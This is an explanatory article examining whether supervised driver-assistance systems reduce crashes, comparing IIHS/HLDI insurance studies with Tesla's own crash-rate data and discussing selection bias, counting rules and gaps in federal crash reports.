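Crash files cannot show how often drivers overrely on automation, because they omit inattentive drivers who did not crash. Suppose 1,000 drivers each meet a hazard that the car misses. If 100 of them are inattentive and half of those crash, while 1% of the attentive drivers crash, there will be 50 crashes with inattentive drivers and 9 with attentive ones. If only 10 are inattentive and half of those crash, while 0.1% of the attentive drivers crash, there will be 5 crashes with inattentive drivers and about 1 with an attentive one. Inattentive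 drivers account for roughly 85% of crashes in both cases, although inattention is ten times as common in the first.

The NTSB also chooses which crashes to investigate, and it tends to choose those that raise new safety questions, so these six crashes are not a representative sample of Level 2 driving. They cannot show whether the same people would have crashed while driving manually, which is especially uncertain for the drunk driver in Philadelphia.

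At the hearing on the Ford crashes, NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy said these systems are convenient but do not improve safety, according to Associated Press' *Citing PA crash, federal safety regulators say hands-free driving doesn't improve safety* (2026). She reasoned that people who use them often pay less attention to the road. The two crashes illustrate her argument, but only a comparison of crash rates across many cars could show whether the systems make driving safer overall.

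## Do supervised systems crash less than ordinary driving?

A crash rate reflects the driver and the automation together, so it can show whether supervision works on balance, but not how attentive drivers are. A poor system with alert drivers can have the same crash rate as a good system with inattentive ones.

Researchers have compared cars with partial automation to similar cars without it. Tesla has compared miles driven with its system on and off. The two methods give very different answers.

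### BMW and Nissan

The best-known independent results come from IIHS (2024) and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI). Both studied Nissan Rogues from 2017–19 and BMWs from 2013–17. HLDI counted insurance claims for damage to other people's vehicles, while Jessica Cicchino of IIHS counted police-reported crashes in 17 states. The table compares each group of Rogues with Rogues that had none of these features.

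| Equipment on the Rogue | Damage claims (HLDI) | Front-to-rear crashes (Cicchino) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision warning and emergency braking | 8% lower | 49% lower |
| The same, plus adaptive cruise control | No further benefit | 54% lower |
| The same, plus lane centring (ProPILOT Assist) | No further benefit | 62% lower |

HLDI's BMW results were similar. Collision warning and emergency braking cut damage claims by 13%, and BMWs that also had adaptive cruise control showed a 25% reduction. Partial automation brought no further statistically significant reduction.

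Insurance claims do not show whether the system was on or what kind of road the car was using, so a real benefit could be hard to see. If owners used the system for 10% of their miles and it halved crashes on those miles, their total crashes would fall by about 5%, or less if those miles were already safer than the rest.

Cicchino looked for such a hidden benefit by counting only the types of crash that partial automation might prevent, and by separating highways from other roads. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had about 17% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with everything except lane centring, and 44% fewer lane-departure crashes than Rogues with no such features. But the apparent benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. Below 37 mph, its lane centring works only behind another vehicle.

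Something else about these cars or their owners must therefore explain much of the difference. Better headlights may be one cause, since Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have them and the gap was widest in the dark. But better headlights cut single-vehicle crashes at night by only about 15%, too little to account for a 44% difference, so other causes probably contributed. For BMWs, Cicchino could study only lane-departure crashes, and partial automation had no significant effect on them.

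A major advantage of comparing whole cars is that it counts all of an owner's driving, so the result does not depend on where the owner chooses to switch the system on. The method's main weaknesses are the dilution described above and the differences between people who buy different versions of a car.

The systems studied were also old, and IIHS acknowledges that newer ones may be more effective. Neither of the studied systems drove on city streets as Tesla's does. The studies found little evidence of an added benefit from partial automation, but they did not find that it caused crashes.

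IIHS and HLDI do not appear to have published a newer crash study of partial automation. Claims Journal's *HLDI* (2026) describes the closest later work, an HLDI study of Mazdas from 2015 to 2023, which found that the benefits of crash avoidance features grew as Mazda combined and updated them. Emergency braking alone cut damage claims by 13%, according to Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026).

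### Tesla's crash rates by road type

Tesla's application for European approval contains a much more favourable result, based on North American driving from January to October 2025. Tesla counts a crash as major if it sets off an airbag or another single-use restraint. The comparison group is manually driven Teslas with active safety features such as emergency braking.

| Road | Major crashes per million miles, system on | By hand | Difference (95% confidence interval) | Crashes with the system on |
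|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower (34–54%) | 142 |
| Arterial (main through road) | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower (55–78%) | 29 |
| Urban collector (busy local road) | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower (41–57%) | 162 |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower (21–55%) | 49 |

These differences are not due to chance. The Dutch vehicle authority spent several months auditing the data with Tesla, checking for duplicates and for crashes recorded in the wrong column. The audit makes the counts more credible, but the two kinds of driving are still not comparable.

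Tesla states that it did not control for traffic density, weather and road surface, time of day, or complex situations such as roadworks or a difficult merge. It tells regulators to read the comparisons as associations and "not as causal estimates from a randomized experiment". Elsewhere in the same application, it calls supervised driving "demonstrably safer than manual driving", which is a causal claim.

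The figures also offer some evidence on whether drivers supervise less well as automation improves. On urban collectors, the major crash rate with the system on fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the distance driven there grew more than fivefold. If drivers paid less attention as the software improved, the better software probably prevented more crashes than the inattention caused, unless the added miles were also easier to drive. On highways the rate rose by 17%, which could easily be due to chance.

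### How easy miles lower the crash rate

Drivers choose when to switch the system on, and that choice can produce a lower crash rate without any improvement in safety. Suppose that, with the system on or off, a highway has 0.1 crashes per million miles on easy stretches and 0.5 on hard ones, such as those that are wet, dark or full of merging traffic.

| | Easy miles | Hard miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
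|---|---|---|---|---|
| System on | 90 million | 10 million | 9 + 5 = 14 | 0.14 |
| By hand | 50 million | 50 million | 5 + 25 = 30 | 0.30 |

The system appears to cut crashes by 53%, although it does not change the crash rate on any stretch of road. Even if it raised the crash rate by 20% everywhere, it would have about 17 crashes, compared with 30 for manual drivers, and would still appear 44% safer.

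Tesla's data contain a mild version of this effect. Highways made up 63% of the miles driven with the system on and 46% of those driven manually. With all roads combined, the rate of major crashes is 61% lower with the system on than in manual driving. It would be 48% lower if the system's miles had the same mix of roads as the manual miles. Separating the road types removes that distortion, but a similar one can occur within each type.

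Crash rates can vary widely with conditions, even on one type of road. Manually driven Teslas had 0.31 major crashes per million highway miles in the first quarter of 2024 and 0.18 from April to October, most likely because of winter weather and darkness. This 1.7-fold difference is almost as large as the 1.8-fold difference between manual and supervised highway driving in 2025. If drivers often take over in bad weather, or the system is unavailable then, weather could explain a good part of Tesla's highway result.

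Selection can also bias the comparison against the system. If people switch it on when sleepy, as Tesla's in-car message suggests, some supervised miles are riskier than ordinary ones. Nobody outside Tesla can tell which effect is larger.

### Which crashes count

The crash rate of a supervised system depends on the rule for deciding whether the system was driving. Tesla counts a crash against the system if it was active at any point in the five seconds before impact. NHTSA requires a report if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash.

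If a partially automated car drifts towards a barrier and the driver grabs the wheel, swerves and hits a lorry seven seconds later, Tesla would count this as a manual crash, but NHTSA would expect a report. NHTSA's 30-second window can also include crashes unrelated to the automation. A car at 70 mph covers more than 900 metres in that time, so a driver might take over, leave the highway and crash on the exit ramp for other reasons.

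The choice of window probably does not explain all of Tesla's highway result. To make the two rates equal, Tesla would have to reclassify about 104 manual crashes as crashes under the system, which now number 142. If a longer window raised that count by a fifth, the system's advantage would shrink from 45% to about 33%. Tesla could settle the question by publishing the figures for several windows.

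Tesla's severity threshold can also miss serious collisions with pedestrians. Tesla counts a crash as minor if no restraint fires but the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. When a two-tonne car hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the car slows by only about 2 km/h, so unless a restraint fires, the collision counts as neither major nor minor, even if the pedestrian dies. Tesla's crash rates are therefore weakest as evidence about crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, which matter most on city streets.

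Very severe crashes can also be missing from Tesla's data. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, writes that in several fatal crashes the damage was so great that Tesla said it never received any data. Crashes in manual driving can go unrecorded for the same reason, so the missing data biases the comparison only if it is more common with the system on. Tesla does not publish a separate death rate.

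Koopman notes that General Motors claims zero at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles with Super Cruise. At the rate Tesla reports for manual highway driving, a fleet would have about 150 major crashes over that distance. GM's claim covers only at-fault crashes, which may explain much of the difference, so it cannot be compared with Tesla's numbers.

### Ten times safer, or three?

Tesla's advertising has instead compared its technology with the average American vehicle. In 2025 its executives said the technology was ten times safer than human drivers. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, recalculated that figure for a Reuters investigation. Tesla had counted its own crashes only when an airbag deployed, but had counted other vehicles' crashes whenever a vehicle needed towing, which happens in many milder collisions. When Benedetti counted only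 airbag crashes for both, the factor of ten fell to about three.

Benedetti does not think that the system is three times safer either. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, and most carmakers have added emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring since those older vehicles were built. The ten-times figure also included Autopilot, which people used mainly on highways. Tesla dropped Autopilot from the comparison in November 2025 and now claims a factor of about seven, but it still compares crashes that set off an airbag with crashes that required a tow.

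Tesla explains on its website how it estimates the American average. Federal data do not separate highways from other roads the way Tesla does, so Tesla splits the national rate using the ratio from its own manually driven cars. It estimates the national rate of minor crashes by applying its own cars' ratio of minor to major crashes. The claim about minor crashes is therefore not based on separate data about minor crashes in other makes.

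Tesla says that comparing crash rates within its own fleet is more direct than comparing them with the national average. Its November 2025 highway figures were 8.9 million miles per major crash with the system on and 5 million for manual driving with active safety features. Koopman divided the first by the second and got a ratio of 1.8, compared with the 5.9 that Tesla claimed against the national average. Koopman would not rely on the 1.8 either, because owners use the system on easier miles, and concludes that supervised driving could be more or less dangerous than manual driving.

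That verdict on the advertising is fair. The European application is better evidence because it compares Teslas with Teslas on four types of road. Selection would have to be strong to produce a 69% difference on arterial roads by itself, so a large overall increase in major crashes looks unlikely. The data do not show how much of the difference, if any, is due to the system.

Ten of the 11 researchers Reuters consulted called the published statistics misleading marketing. Stan (2026) reports in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that Tesla had also shown self-published figures to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands.

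Evidence from European roads is still limited. Tesla's engineering vehicles drove 793,000 miles there without a collision that Tesla attributed to the system's performance. At the North American rate for supervised driving, a fleet would average only 0.16 major crashes over that distance, so even a much worse system would probably have had none.

Customers have since driven much farther. According to 苏, Tesla reported in July 2026 that there had been no major crashes in 41.9 million highway kilometres across five EU countries, and six collisions in 23.8 million kilometres on other roads. Tesla estimated that the system was 2.8 times as safe as manual driving on non-highway roads, but with only six collisions, chance alone leaves a range of about 1.3 to 7.6 for that factor. Tesla also claimed a factor of 8.5 for highways, but calculating one from zero crashes requires a further assumption.

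### The gaps in federal crash reports

American carmakers must report a Level 2 crash to NHTSA if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash and it involved a death, a trip to hospital, a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle that needed towing. The NTSB found that Tesla submitted 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, from July 2021 to December 2025. Ford submitted 35, and nine carmakers submitted fewer than ten each.

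These numbers mostly reflect how carmakers learn about crashes. Tesla's cars automatically send it crash data, which accounted for 83% of its reports. Ford's data programmes do not transmit whether an airbag has deployed. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash almost two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB contacted it. Yet more than half of the 2023 models from nine large carmakers, including Ford, had lane centring.

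The NTSB concluded that the database probably does not include all of these crashes. It asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their makers of any crash that meets the reporting criteria. Even a complete count would not give a crash rate, because carmakers do not have to report how many miles customers drive with the system on.

This makes rising crash counts hard to interpret. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a pseudonymous blog post, counts 414 non-highway Tesla crashes with airbag deployment in the first nine months of 2026, up 186% in a year. Tesla's own reports show the non-highway share of miles rising from 36% to 42% over a similar period. More subscribers, more city driving and worse performance could each raise the count, and the federal data are not enough to separate their effects.

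Tesla also withholds details of its crashes from the public version of the database as confidential business information. In a letter from the Office of Senator Markey (2026), two Democratic senators asked NHTSA to require mileage, road type, operating conditions and the method behind any public safety claim. NHTSA has described the database as an early warning of defects rather than a way to compare companies. Without mileage, the database can still serve that purpose but can't show whether supervised driving is safer.

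### What would be convincing

A convincing study would compare supervised and manual driving on the same roads in the same conditions, with similar cars and drivers. Tesla could match each supervised trip with manual trips by the same owner on the same stretch of road, at a similar hour and in similar weather. Tesla says it cannot currently sort its fleet data by weather or time of day, but outside researchers could add weather records if they had the place and time of each trip.

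Waymo's studies show part of what is possible in comparing crash rates. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for road type and neighbourhood, and publishes with outside researchers in peer-reviewed journals. The comparison is easier in one respect than it is for supervised systems, because no driver decides when to switch the automation on.

Random assignment would address the problem that drivers choose when to use the system. Tesla could offer a year's free subscription to randomly selected owners and compare all their driving, with the system on or off, with that of owners who received no offer. If the first group used the system for 40% of its miles, and the system halved major crashes on those miles, the group's total would fall by about 20%. At roughly 0.5 major crashes per million miles and 10,000 miles a year per car, the study would need about 70,000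 cars in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Tesla has more than three million cars in the United States.

Such a study could not show whether the system prevents deaths, because there would be too few to compare. Axios reports a 2025 US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, and at that rate each group would have about eight deaths.

Independent researchers would also need the underlying records to try other time windows and check for missing crashes. Little information is available to them now. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla redacted the reasons two of its cars had stopped in live traffic lanes, and that the Dutch approval file is also sealed. A university or an insurers' institute could analyse the records under a confidentiality agreement, without publishing where any owner had driven.
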